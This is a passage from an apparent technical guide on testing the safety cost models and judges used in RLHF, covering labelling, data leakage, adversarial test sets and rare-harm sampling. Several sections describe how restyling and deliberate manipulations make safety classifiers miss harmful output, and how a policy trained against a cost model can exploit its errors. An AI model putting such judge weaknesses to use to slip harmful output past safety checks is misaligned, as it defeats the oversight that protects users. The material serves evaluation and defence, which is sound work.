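Expert labels can also be unreliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 model responses about mental health on eight factors, using a shared rubric. Reliability ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum. Responses about suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement. The psychiatrists differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Through interviews, the researchers traced these differences to clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient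 engaged. Three people are too few to represent a profession, and the factors covered quality as well as safety. Still, averaging such ratings could produce a target that none of the experts would defend.

### A labelling procedure

1. Write a rubric and try it out. It should state what the label records and how to treat refusals, warnings, changes of subject and instructions that would not work. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, told its annotators to treat discussion of a risk as safe unless the response recommended or normalised the dangerous action. Two annotators both labelled 45 responses in a first round to measure their agreement.

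2. Hide the cost score, and mix high-scoring and low-scoring responses in random order. Labels stop being an independent check once annotators can guess the expected answer. In *BeaverTails*, annotators ranked responses that already carried safety labels, and the rules placed every safe response above every unsafe one. Rankings and labels in that dataset therefore agree partly by design.

3. Send specialised harms, such as medical advice or computer exploits, to people who can judge whether the content is dangerous. Use several experts for each response and keep their labels separate, so that a consistent difference between them remains visible.

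4. Collect extra labels near the threshold. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, gave ten annotators the relevant rule for each item. Their individual labels matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time on responses written to lie close to the policy boundary. The other items were all user requests, so the boundary may not explain the whole drop.

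5. Adjudicate mistakes, but keep the original votes. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, a senior researcher decided the 4.2% of cases in which three annotators gave three different answers. Three yes-or-no labels always produce a majority, so a two-to-one split should trigger the review instead. The cost score should play no part in choosing what to review. If reviewers recheck only the responses where label and score conflict, they correct the label errors that count against the cost model and leave those that happen to favour it.

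6. Grade severity separately. Ji and colleagues note that a response that falls into several harm categories is not necessarily worse than one that falls into a single category, so a count of categories cannot replace a grade. Nor can the compliance scale, on which full compliance with a mild request ranks above partial compliance with a catastrophic one.

A severity grade can follow the damage that would be likely if someone acted on the response:

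| Grade | Likely damage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A refusal, or a warning about soda and teeth |
| 1 | Minor injury or loss | Advice to hold soda in your mouth |
| 2 | Serious injury or loss to one person or a few | Advice to stop taking prescribed insulin |
| 3 | Death or serious injury on a large scale | Working instructions for a chemical weapon |

The grade should not depend on how likely the policy is to produce the response, because testers estimate that likelihood separately and would otherwise count it twice.

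### Grading a policy with its own cost model

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use the cost model to evaluate the finished policy. This is circular, because a harmful response that the cost model scores at −2 counts as safe in both training and evaluation. The policy can produce more such responses while its measured safety rate improves.

Peng and colleagues trained their policies against the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF and then used the same model to grade them. They warn that it may be biased, and they did not use it on prompts from other datasets, where it might be inaccurate. As a second check they had GPT-4o grade responses to 100 prompts from the same test set:

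| Policy | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Alpaca-7B) | 44.0% | 48% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 81% |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 69% |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 96.1% | 94% |

The cost model was slightly stricter than GPT-4o on the starting model and more lenient on the Safe RLHF policy, as one would expect if training had exploited the cost model's errors. But the gap is just as large for SACPO, which learns directly from preference data without reinforcement learning, and it almost disappears for Peng and colleagues' own policy, which did train against the cost model. Each GPT-4o figure could also be off by about eight points, because only 100 prompts were used. The comparison gives reason to distrust the cost model's percentages, but it doesn't measure how much circularity inflated them.

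GPT-4o wasn't a fully independent judge either. Its instructions listed the same 14 categories, so it shared any gaps in the definition of harm. It was also instructed to reward helpfulness. Dai and colleagues did better by having crowdworkers label the final policy's responses. But those crowdworkers may share some blind spots with the people who labelled the training data if both groups learned the rules from the same guides.

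### When two models agree

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared scores from the same cost model with GPT-4's safety scores on one model's answers to *BeaverTails* prompts. The correlation was −0.77, negative because a high GPT-4 score means safe. They took this as support for using cost scores to measure safety, but the comparison included no human labels.

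A correlation of this size shows that the two models respond to many of the same features, which might be harmful content or the wording of a refusal. Like a ranking, it can't be used to check the zero point, because adding 5 to every cost score would leave it at −0.77. Clear cases can also produce most of a correlation. Chen and colleagues' examples are a refusal to help steal an ambulance, which scored −19.6, and a list of pranks to play on a senile person, which scored 23.4. Two models could score thousands of such cases similarly and still both be wrong about the responses near zero.

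Adding more model judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 300 pairs of responses from the Safe RLHF data. The judges matched the human preference 71% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

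$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which here gives about 1.4. The majority vote of the three was right on 68% of pairs, slightly less often than the judges were individually.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human preference labels, since three judges that correctly disagree with a bad label would all be counted as wrong. But label mistakes can't easily explain the same judges' error correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, another set of response pairs, where they were right 92% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading judges from different companies as between three of Google's. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the judges'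 accuracy and shared mistakes.

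## Building held-out and adversarial test sets

Good labels cannot make up for a poor choice of outputs. A cost model may score one language model's short refusals correctly and still fail on long answers, on outputs from a new attack, or on harmless advice about poison. No single collection of outputs reveals all of these errors, so a full test needs at least five sets:

- *Familiar outputs* resemble the training data. They show whether the cost model learned its task at all.
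- *Near-threshold outputs* have cost scores around zero, where a small error changes the verdict.
- *Outputs from new attack families* come from ways of getting round safety training that were absent from the cost model's own training data. They show whether it can detect harm only when it has seen the attack before.
- *Outputs from other models* show whether its accuracy depends on one model's way of writing.
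- *Harmless texts with alarming words* show whether its scores follow meaning or vocabulary.

### Familiar outputs and leakage

Long answers, later turns of a conversation and ordinary requests are all unfamiliar to a cost model trained on the smaller release of *BeaverTails*. A single model, Alpaca-7B, wrote all 30,207 responses in that release. They average 61 words and answer short, provocative questions, most of which come from attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question of each conversation.

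Developers usually make a familiar test set by holding back part of the training data. If they choose that part at random, closely related items end up in both the training and test sets, which is called leakage. Three quarters of the prompts in this release have exactly three responses. If 10% of responses go into the test set at random, then for a test response to one of these prompts, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.1²) that at least one of the prompt's other two responses is in the training data. The cost model can learn that the prompt usually draws harmful answers, and then score the test response correctly from the prompt alone.

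Cost models train on comparisons, which can make leakage worse. The release has 30,144 harmlessness comparisons, so each response appears in about two of them. If developers split the comparisons at random, about 90% of test responses also appear in the training set, word for word, with the same safety label.

Ji and colleagues say only that their split was 9:1. Their cost model matched 95.6% of the test labels, which is surprisingly high. Annotators agreed 82% of the time in the larger *BeaverTails* release, which implies that a typical annotator gives the more common label about 90% of the time. No model can match a new annotator's labels more often than that on average. The labels in the smaller release may be cleaner, but leakage between the training and test sets would also explain the result.

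The remedy is to assign each prompt to training or testing first, then keep all its responses, comparisons and labels in the same set. Paraphrases of the prompt should go in that set too. The larger release has 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, so splitting it by row would put identical text in both sets.

Developers should hold out whole attack families as well as prompts, since one attack can apply the same pattern to hundreds of different requests. If they try every attack on every request, and hold out 20% of the requests and 20% of the families, 64% of the outputs remain for training. Another 4% combine a new request with a new attack, which is the hardest test. The other 32% have either a new request or a new attack, and comparing these two groups shows which kind of novelty harms calibration more.

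Testers who receive a finished cost model can't change which examples were held out of its training. To avoid testing it on examples it was trained on, they can search its published training data for their test prompts and write new prompts after its release. Choosing a benchmark with a different name from the training datasets offers less protection, because the examples may still overlap. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on a public dataset and noted that three were released after the dataset, so their developers might have trained them on the same or similar examples.

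### Outputs near the threshold

A near-threshold set might contain outputs that score between −1 and +1, where the implied chance of harm runs from 27% to 73%. Such outputs may be scarce, so testers may have to score many outputs and then draw at random from those in that range.

A tester can select outputs by cost score without biasing a calibration test, because calibration concerns the share of harmful outputs *at a given score*, but selecting by label does bias the test. Suppose a cost model gives 100 outputs a 20% chance of harm, and 20 of them are harmful. If the tester balances the set by discarding three quarters of the harmless outputs, 20 of each remain. The observed rate is then 50%, so a perfectly calibrated model seems to understate harm badly. Selecting by another model's verdict can distort the rate in the same way.

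Outputs that score near the threshold are also different from outputs with borderline content. A response that divides annotators may score −8, and a plain refusal may score 0.5. Testers who want borderline cases have to choose them by content rather than by score, for example by asking people to write responses close to the limits of the rubric.

### Changing the wording but not the harm

Eiras and colleagues started with 100 labelled responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, as formal news and as a story. A human annotator relabelled the rewritten responses and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed their harmfulness. The researchers then ran four judges on every version. They also tried three kinds of manipulation that kept the harmful content but altered the output to mislead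 the judge.

| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | Missed harm, worst manipulation | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% | 12% | 6% |

Changing only the style of harmful responses raised the share that classifiers missed by up to 24 percentage points, though using bullet points made almost no difference. The test had only 50 harmful responses, so each one counts for two points. The HarmBench classifier's increase is a net change of 12 responses, which is hard to attribute to chance, while WildGuard's is only five.

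The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if the style lowered the scores of harmful and harmless responses alike. In a cost model, such a shift would loosen the constraint, because the policy could lower its average score by telling more stories without becoming safer.

The manipulations hurt the judges' performance more. WildGuard was the most accurate judge on the original responses, at 93%, but it missed every harmful output under two of the three manipulations. The HarmBench classifier was the most robust, yet a stronger version of one manipulation made it miss 94% of harmful outputs. Accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore did not predict accuracy under attack.

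An adversarial test set can show that a cost model has a weakness, but not how often a policy would exploit it. That depends on training, because reinforcement learning favours outputs with lower cost scores. Even a weakness that never affects the starting policy's outputs belongs in the test set, since the policy may learn to exploit it.

### New attacks and other models

Real attacks can change an output's content, style and fluency all at once, and the result depends on the model under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured these effects with 6,642 human labels. The study used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench against four models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and compared five attacks: plain requests, two methods based on optimisation, one on repeated sampling and one on automated rewriting.

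They then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four judges. They cut the data to 2,746 outputs so that each combination of attack and model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. The judges did little better on this set than random guessing, which would be right half the time. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall. A tester who tries every attack on one model, or one attack on every model, could therefore miss the worst combinations.

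Moving the cut-off did not help much. The researchers measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a harmful output scores higher than a harmless one, which does not depend on any cut-off. When the judge JailJudge scored Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The lowest value was for an attack optimised against a safety judge's scores. Of the five attacks, this one is closest to what happens when a policy trains against a cost model, although results from one judge and one model are weak evidence.

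#### What the filter hides

The near-chance accuracy comes partly from how the researchers selected outputs. They first ran a separate judge, StrongREJECT, and had people rate only the outputs it flagged as harmful. People found 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but the counts imply 22%. It also reports fewer outputs at each step up the harmfulness scale, which supports the counts.

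So nearly four in five of the labelled outputs were false alarms from StrongREJECT. The filter had already removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should get right. Suppose a judge is correct on 9,000 plain refusals and on half of 1,000 harder outputs. Its accuracy is 95% on the full set and 50% on the filtered set. Only the first figure describes its accuracy on everything the models produced.

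Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT didn't flag, so the number of harmful outputs it missed is also unknown. That number could be large, because the sampling attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. If a million outputs went unflagged and one in a thousand was harmful, StrongREJECT would have missed 1,000 harmful outputs, compared with the 1,437 in the labelled data. Testers who use a filter to save money should also label a random sample of the outputs it doesn't flag.

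False alarms can make an attack look stronger than it is. Evaluators commonly count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its outputs, so an attack that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after researchers corrected for this. A tester who generates outputs until the cost model flags one, then labels it "harmful", would fill the test set with the same kind of error.

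The researchers also released 971 outputs on which at most one of the four judges had matched the human label. To check whether such outputs are hard in general, they left out each judge in turn and looked at the outputs that the other three all got wrong. The omitted judge's accuracy on those outputs fell as low as 17%. The set is therefore a useful stress test for a new cost model, but the model's error rate on it doesn't measure how often the model errs in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the outputs for being difficult. They also released a set with the opposite bias, made up of the 41 requests that judges handle best, on which accuracy averaged 70%.

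#### Drawing on several models

Each model that supplies outputs for a test set should supply both harmful and harmless ones. If one model supplies all the refusals and another supplies all the harmful answers, a cost model could separate them by style alone. A set made up of a well-behaved model's outputs is also too easy. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4, a moderation model and human annotators judge four models' answers to 140 prompts. The three disagreed much less about the two safer models than about the Alpaca models.

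### Harmless text with alarming words

A cost model can avoid missing harm by flagging almost everything. To catch this error, a test needs harmless responses that contain words such as "kill" or "poison". These should include both helpful answers to innocent questions and refusals that mention the harm requested.

Pandit and colleagues ran the most direct published test of this kind, as part of their case for replacing Safe RLHF's cost model with their own classifier. They took 1,000 prompts from their own data, generated responses with both their policy and the Safe RLHF policy, and compared the classifier and the cost model with human verdicts. They also retrained their classifier on the Safe RLHF data and tested it on 1,000 held-out examples from that data, 466 safe and 534 harmful.

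| Responses | Scorer | Safe responses passed | Harmful responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF policy | Safe RLHF cost model | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF policy | New classifier | 714 | 72 |
| New policy | Safe RLHF cost model | 217 | 13 |
| New policy | New classifier | 842 | 56 |
| Held-out Safe RLHF data | Safe RLHF cost model | 44 | 0 |
| Held-out Safe RLHF data | New classifier, retrained | 444 | 8 |

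The older cost model classified only 94 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses as safe, although humans judged at least 714 to be safe. It rejected at least 88% of the safe responses. The labelling rule cannot explain these rejections. Pandit and colleagues count a response as unsafe if it contains anything that could assist malicious use, whatever the user's intent, and such a strict rule should make a strict cost model look more accurate.

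Pandit and colleagues' own classifier has the opposite problem of passing harmful responses. At least 714 of the 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy were safe, so at most 286 were harmful, and the classifier passed 72 of those. It therefore missed at least a quarter of that policy's harmful responses and, by the same reasoning, at least 35% of the new policy's. Pandit and colleagues instead report that about 91% and 94% of the responses it passed were safe. Those figures look reassuring because most of the responses were safe to begin with.

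This had not shown up on a small, familiar test set. On 48 held-out examples from its own dataset, the classifier was 98% accurate and caught all 21 harmful responses.

#### The XSTest scores

Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark that, as *RewardAnything* (2025) explains, looks for models that refuse safe prompts because they resemble unsafe ones. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 harmful ones. The researchers combined the results into one score, giving the safe prompts a weight of 0.7 and the harmful ones 0.3:

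| Judged by | Safe RLHF policy's responses | New policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| New classifier | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Humans | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Passing more responses as safe seems to raise the score on both halves of the benchmark. On the 200 harmful prompts, Pandit and colleagues report only 14 "correct refusals" by the Safe RLHF policy under the older cost model. If flagging a response to a harmful prompt counted as correct, a model that flags almost everything would have got nearly all 200. The count makes sense only if passing a refusal as safe counts as correct. In that case, a scorer that passed every response would get a perfect 1.00, and the new classifier's lead over the humans means it passed some responses they did not.

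Reporting the two halves separately is more informative. *CARMO* (2024), a study of reward modelling, lists results for language models that had to choose the better of two responses to XSTest prompts. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly on 98% of the prompts that should be answered but only 84% of those that should be refused. GPT-4o got 95% and 97%, and a single weighted score would hide most of the difference between the two models.

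#### Which cost model, and which cut-off?

On the held-out Safe RLHF data, the older cost model was right on 578 of 1,000 examples (57.8%). Its developers had reported 95.6% on data from the same project, and leakage is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

How Pandit and colleagues used the model may explain part of this. They call it the Safe RLHF cost model, without naming a version or stating a cut-off. The Peking University group behind Safe RLHF has released more than one cost model, including those described in PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model* and *beaver-7b-v2.0-cost*. The first gives raw scores with no fixed range, such as −10.75 for a friendly greeting, but the scores that Pandit and colleagues report for the older model all lie between 0.59 and 0.99. A sigmoid would turn −10.75 into 0.00002 and push most other scores close to 0 or 1, so they may have rescaled the scores in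 some other way. If so, a cut-off of 0.5 might not correspond to zero on the original scale.

*RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether a scorer ranks the better of two responses higher, gives a more favourable result. The first released version, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, correctly ranked 81.8% of the pairs in the benchmark's safety category, compared with 50% for random guessing. A wrong cut-off doesn't change rankings, so the same model could produce both results.

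But the cut-off cannot be the whole explanation. In Pandit and colleagues' examples, the older model gave a higher harm score to a plain refusal to help with a murder (0.985) than to an answer that humans had labelled unsafe, about smuggling information past surveillance (0.839). Any cut-off that flagged the unsafe answer would also flag the refusal. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how common it is.

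They were also testing a rival to their own model, on a dataset they built because existing cost models had reacted to alarming words. An expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of its roughly 3,680 examples, and deliberately included such words in some of them. This is a reasonable way to find a weakness, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the weakness matters. The held-out Safe RLHF examples do not have this bias, so the result on them is more damaging if the cut-off was right. Testers who repeat the comparison should record the exact version, keep the raw scores, and first confirm that plainly harmless text scores below zero.

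Pandit and colleagues offer some evidence that the choice of cost model affected the finished policy. They trained policies with every combination of the two cost models and the two forms of penalty, though they leave a fuller separation of the two changes to future work. On 200 adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, humans judged 57% of responses safe with the original combination, 71% after changing only the cost model, 67.5% after changing only the penalty, and 91.5% after changing both. The four policies ranked in the same order when WildGuard was used as an outside judge. The new cost model differs from the old one in its starting model, training data and loss, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped.

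### Test sets and their biases

| Test set | Error it exposes | Selection bias it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar outputs | Failure to learn the labelling rule | Leakage inflates accuracy, and the outputs may all come from one model |
| Near-threshold outputs | Wrong verdicts and probabilities around zero | Harmful outputs with very low scores are missing |
| Restyled copies of labelled outputs | Scores that depend on wording | Rewriting may change the harm, and testers try only the styles they think of |
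| Outputs from new attack families | Missed harm and false alarms on unfamiliar attacks | A filter hides the harm it missed and fills the set with its own false alarms |
| Outputs from other models | Scores that depend on one model's way of writing | Differences in harm rate between models can pass for accuracy, and the policy may never write this way |
| Harmless texts with alarming words | False alarms caused by vocabulary | Authors may pick cases that a particular cost model fails, and a scorer that passes everything does well |

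## Sampling and estimating rare harmful outputs

To find out how often a policy produces harmful outputs, testers need a random sample of its responses to prompts like those it will receive in use. When the harm is rare, nearly every output in the sample is harmless, so testers learn little about harmful outputs from most of the labels.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose testers label n independent outputs and find none harmful. If the policy's true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 labels, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

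A single harmful output in the sample raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 labels. This can happen even when the policy is much safer than the bound. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 30,000 outputs has a 26% chance of including a harmful one.

The outputs must also be independent, and repeated responses to one prompt are not. Suppose 1% of prompts always draw a harmful response and the rest never do. A tester who takes 100 responses to each of 300 prompts has a 5% chance of missing all the bad prompts and reporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100. The right n here is 300, not 30,000. Using each prompt only once avoids the problem.

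### Sampling by score band

The cost model can help testers decide what to label even if they don't trust its scores. They divide the outputs into bands by score, label a random sample from each band, and weight each band's harm rate by its share of all outputs:

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Here N_h is the number of outputs in band h, N is the total, and p̂_h is the share of labelled outputs in the band that are harmful. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) calls this estimate the stratified human mean. The scores affect only which outputs people label, so a poor cost model makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

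Take 100,000 outputs, of which the cost model flags 1,000 as harmful and passes 99,000. An audit of 1,500 outputs finds the following:

| Band | Outputs | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 800 |
| Passed | 99,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 297 |

The estimated total is 1,097 harmful outputs, a rate of 1.1%. The cost model's recall, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, is 800 out of 1,097, or about 73%. A tester who forgot to weight the raw counts would get a harm rate of 27% and a recall of 99%.

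The 73% recall estimate is also very uncertain, because it depends on just three harmful outputs in a sample of 1,000 passed outputs. The exact 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, or 61 to 865 missed harms among the 99,000 passed outputs. Across that range alone, recall varies from about 48% to 93%. The flagged band adds very little uncertainty. The interval for 400 in 500 runs from 76% to 83%, which moves recall only between 72% and 74%.

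Further labels should therefore go to the passed outputs. Labelling the other 500 flagged outputs would leave the range almost as wide as before. Labelling another 4,000 passed outputs, and finding harm at the same rate, would narrow it to between 62% and 83%. For estimating the overall harm rate, the most efficient plan gives each band labels in proportion to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

In this example, 93% of the labels would go to passed outputs, compared with 67% in the audit. Testers don't know p_h in advance, so they need a small pilot sample to estimate it.

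Splitting the passed outputs into narrower score bands helps if the missed harms cluster just below zero. Suppose 4,000 passed outputs score between −3 and 0 and contain 200 of the 297 missed harms, while the other 95,000 contain 97. With 1,000 labels, dividing them optimally between the two bands cuts the standard error of the estimated number of missed harms from 171 to 124. The gain is modest because the larger band still contributes most of the uncertainty.

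Testers also cannot assume that the lowest band is safe. If they label 500 of its outputs and find no harm, the true rate could still be 0.6%. At that rate, the band would contain about 570 harmful outputs, nearly twice the estimate for all missed harms combined. These would include any severe harm that the cost model confidently scores as safe.

Published results from other classifiers show the benefit of stratified sampling and its limits. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for paragraphs about wages, which are uncommon, in notes of a central bank's meetings with firms. Across 1,000 repeated samples, drawing from ten score bands instead of at random reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports less success with rarer cases.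 The plan was to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts for each benchmark and collect 100 confirmed violations, but the reviewers struggled to find that many, and their intervals for recall were wide.

### Importance sampling

Score bands only help testers choose among outputs that the policy has already produced. If the policy produces a harm once in a million responses, testers need to sample about a million responses to find one example, even with a perfect cost model.

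Importance sampling draws rare cases more often than they occur, then weights the results to correct for this. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube uses variants of the method to estimate the share of its videos that break its rules. For a language model, testers can draw responses from a second, more harm-prone model and weight each one by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the second model.

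Let π be the policy, q the harm-prone model, and h(y) equal to 1 if response y is harmful and 0 otherwise. For a prompt x and k responses drawn from q, the estimated probability of harm is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,h(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

If q is 2,000 times as likely as the policy to produce a certain response, that response has a weight of 1/2,000.

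Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and q makes every harmful response 2,000 times as likely, so that 20% of its responses are harmful. A sample of 500 responses from q contains about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 0.0001, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is 9% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million responses for the same precision, and 500 plain samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful responses.

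The method can also estimate how often the cost model misses harmful responses. Testers count only the responses that people judge harmful but the cost model scores as safe.

#### Shared support and large weights

Every harmful response the policy can give must also be possible under q, a condition called shared support. If q never produces some kind of harm, the weights can't correct for the omission, and the estimate stays too low however many samples testers take. Settings that discard unlikely words during generation can break this condition.

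Even with shared support, estimates can be unreliable if q, the harm-prone model, produces some kinds of harm too rarely. Suppose the policy's harm rate is 1 in 10,000, split equally between kinds A and B. If q produces A in 20% of its responses but B in only 1 in 100,000, each A response has a weight of 0.00025 and each B response has a weight of 5.

With 500 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that B doesn't appear. The estimate is then about 0.00005, half the true rate. It also looks precise, because all the harmful responses in the sample have the same small weight. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, one B response usually appears and raises the estimate to about 0.01, a hundred times the true rate. Almost every individual estimate is therefore wrong, even though the average over many repetitions is correct, as expected in theory.

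Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

where μ is the true rate and r is the share of q's responses that are harmful. The first term shrinks as harm becomes more common in the sample. In the second, χ² measures how far the mix of harmful responses under q differs from the mix under the policy, and it is zero if the two mixes are the same. In the example with A and B, the first term is 4 and the second is about 25,000. The standard error is seven times the true rate, which is worse than the 4.5 times that plain sampling would give with 500 responses.

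Long responses add to the problem because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or word pieces). If q makes each of 200 tokens 5% less likely than the policy does, the weight is about 28,500. Yang and colleagues warn that testers can't rule out under-sampled kinds of harm by inspecting the weights they observe, since the responses with the largest weights are the least likely to appear. They measure the error that 95% of repeated runs stay within, rather than the average error, because rare, large errors dominate the average and a small number of runs may miss them.

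#### Results on language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 313 openly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. They first used plain sampling. For each request, they took one "greedy" response, which uses the model's most likely token at every step, and then 10,000 random ones. An automated judge decided which responses were harmful.

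| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one response per request would thus have missed most of the requests that can get a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B. But false alarms can inflate the right-hand column, just as they inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. If the judge flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" response even if the model never produced one. The true figures could be much lower, because a StrongREJECT judge raised many false alarms in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, though on responses to different attacks.

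Importance sampling matched the plain-sampling estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But plain sampling is a weak check at such low rates, because finding one harmful response in 10,000 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also left out of the comparison any request for which plain sampling found no harm, which removes many of the rarest cases. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low to verify by plain sampling.

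They also found that a harm rate can depend heavily on wording. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without changing its meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful response rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewrite. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, but plain sampling confirmed it. When they sampled 100 responses to each prompt, this model gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. A precise rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for other wordings of the same request.

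Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got much worse results from the same importance-sampling method when they compared it with their own. In 10,000 plain samples on requests about illegal goods, 0.25% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were harmful. Importance sampling with 1,024 samples put the rate at 0.57%, an error of 128.8%. The effective sample size, which measures how many harmful responses effectively contribute to the estimate, was 1.00, meaning that one response determined the result.

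The harm-prone model seems to have been a poor choice for this test. Only 0.39% of its responses were harmful, barely more than with plain sampling. On requests for disinformation and for hate or harassment, it produced harm less often than the original model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that importance sampling fails in general. The paper's own method draws all its text from the original model, but continues more often from partly written responses that look likely to end in harm. Its estimate was off by 25.6%, with an effective sample size of only 1.59, so it was not reliable either.

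In a second experiment, Liu, Didier and colleagues estimated how often a small model writes toxic stories, then widened the definition of "toxic" and reused the same samples. The error from importance sampling grew from 3.2% to 58.1%, because the harm-prone model's samples were concentrated on stories that met the original definition. Testers who change their rubric should therefore draw new samples. They should also avoid relying on the cost model's scores to choose the harm-prone model, since that could leave out the harms that the cost model misses.

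### Forecasting the worst query

A large deployment will include queries that no evaluation has tried, and a few of them may draw harm far more often than the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast how bad the worst of these will be. They start from the elicitation probability of each query, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n,

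$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx a\log n + b$$

where a and b are constants. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives this straight line if the tail of the transformed probabilities behaves like a Gumbel distribution. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation and extend it to larger n.

In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 evaluation queries, the tenth-highest probability of harmful output is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Then −log Q(n) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 queries and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast is therefore that the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would produce harmful output about 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst query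 in the evaluation.

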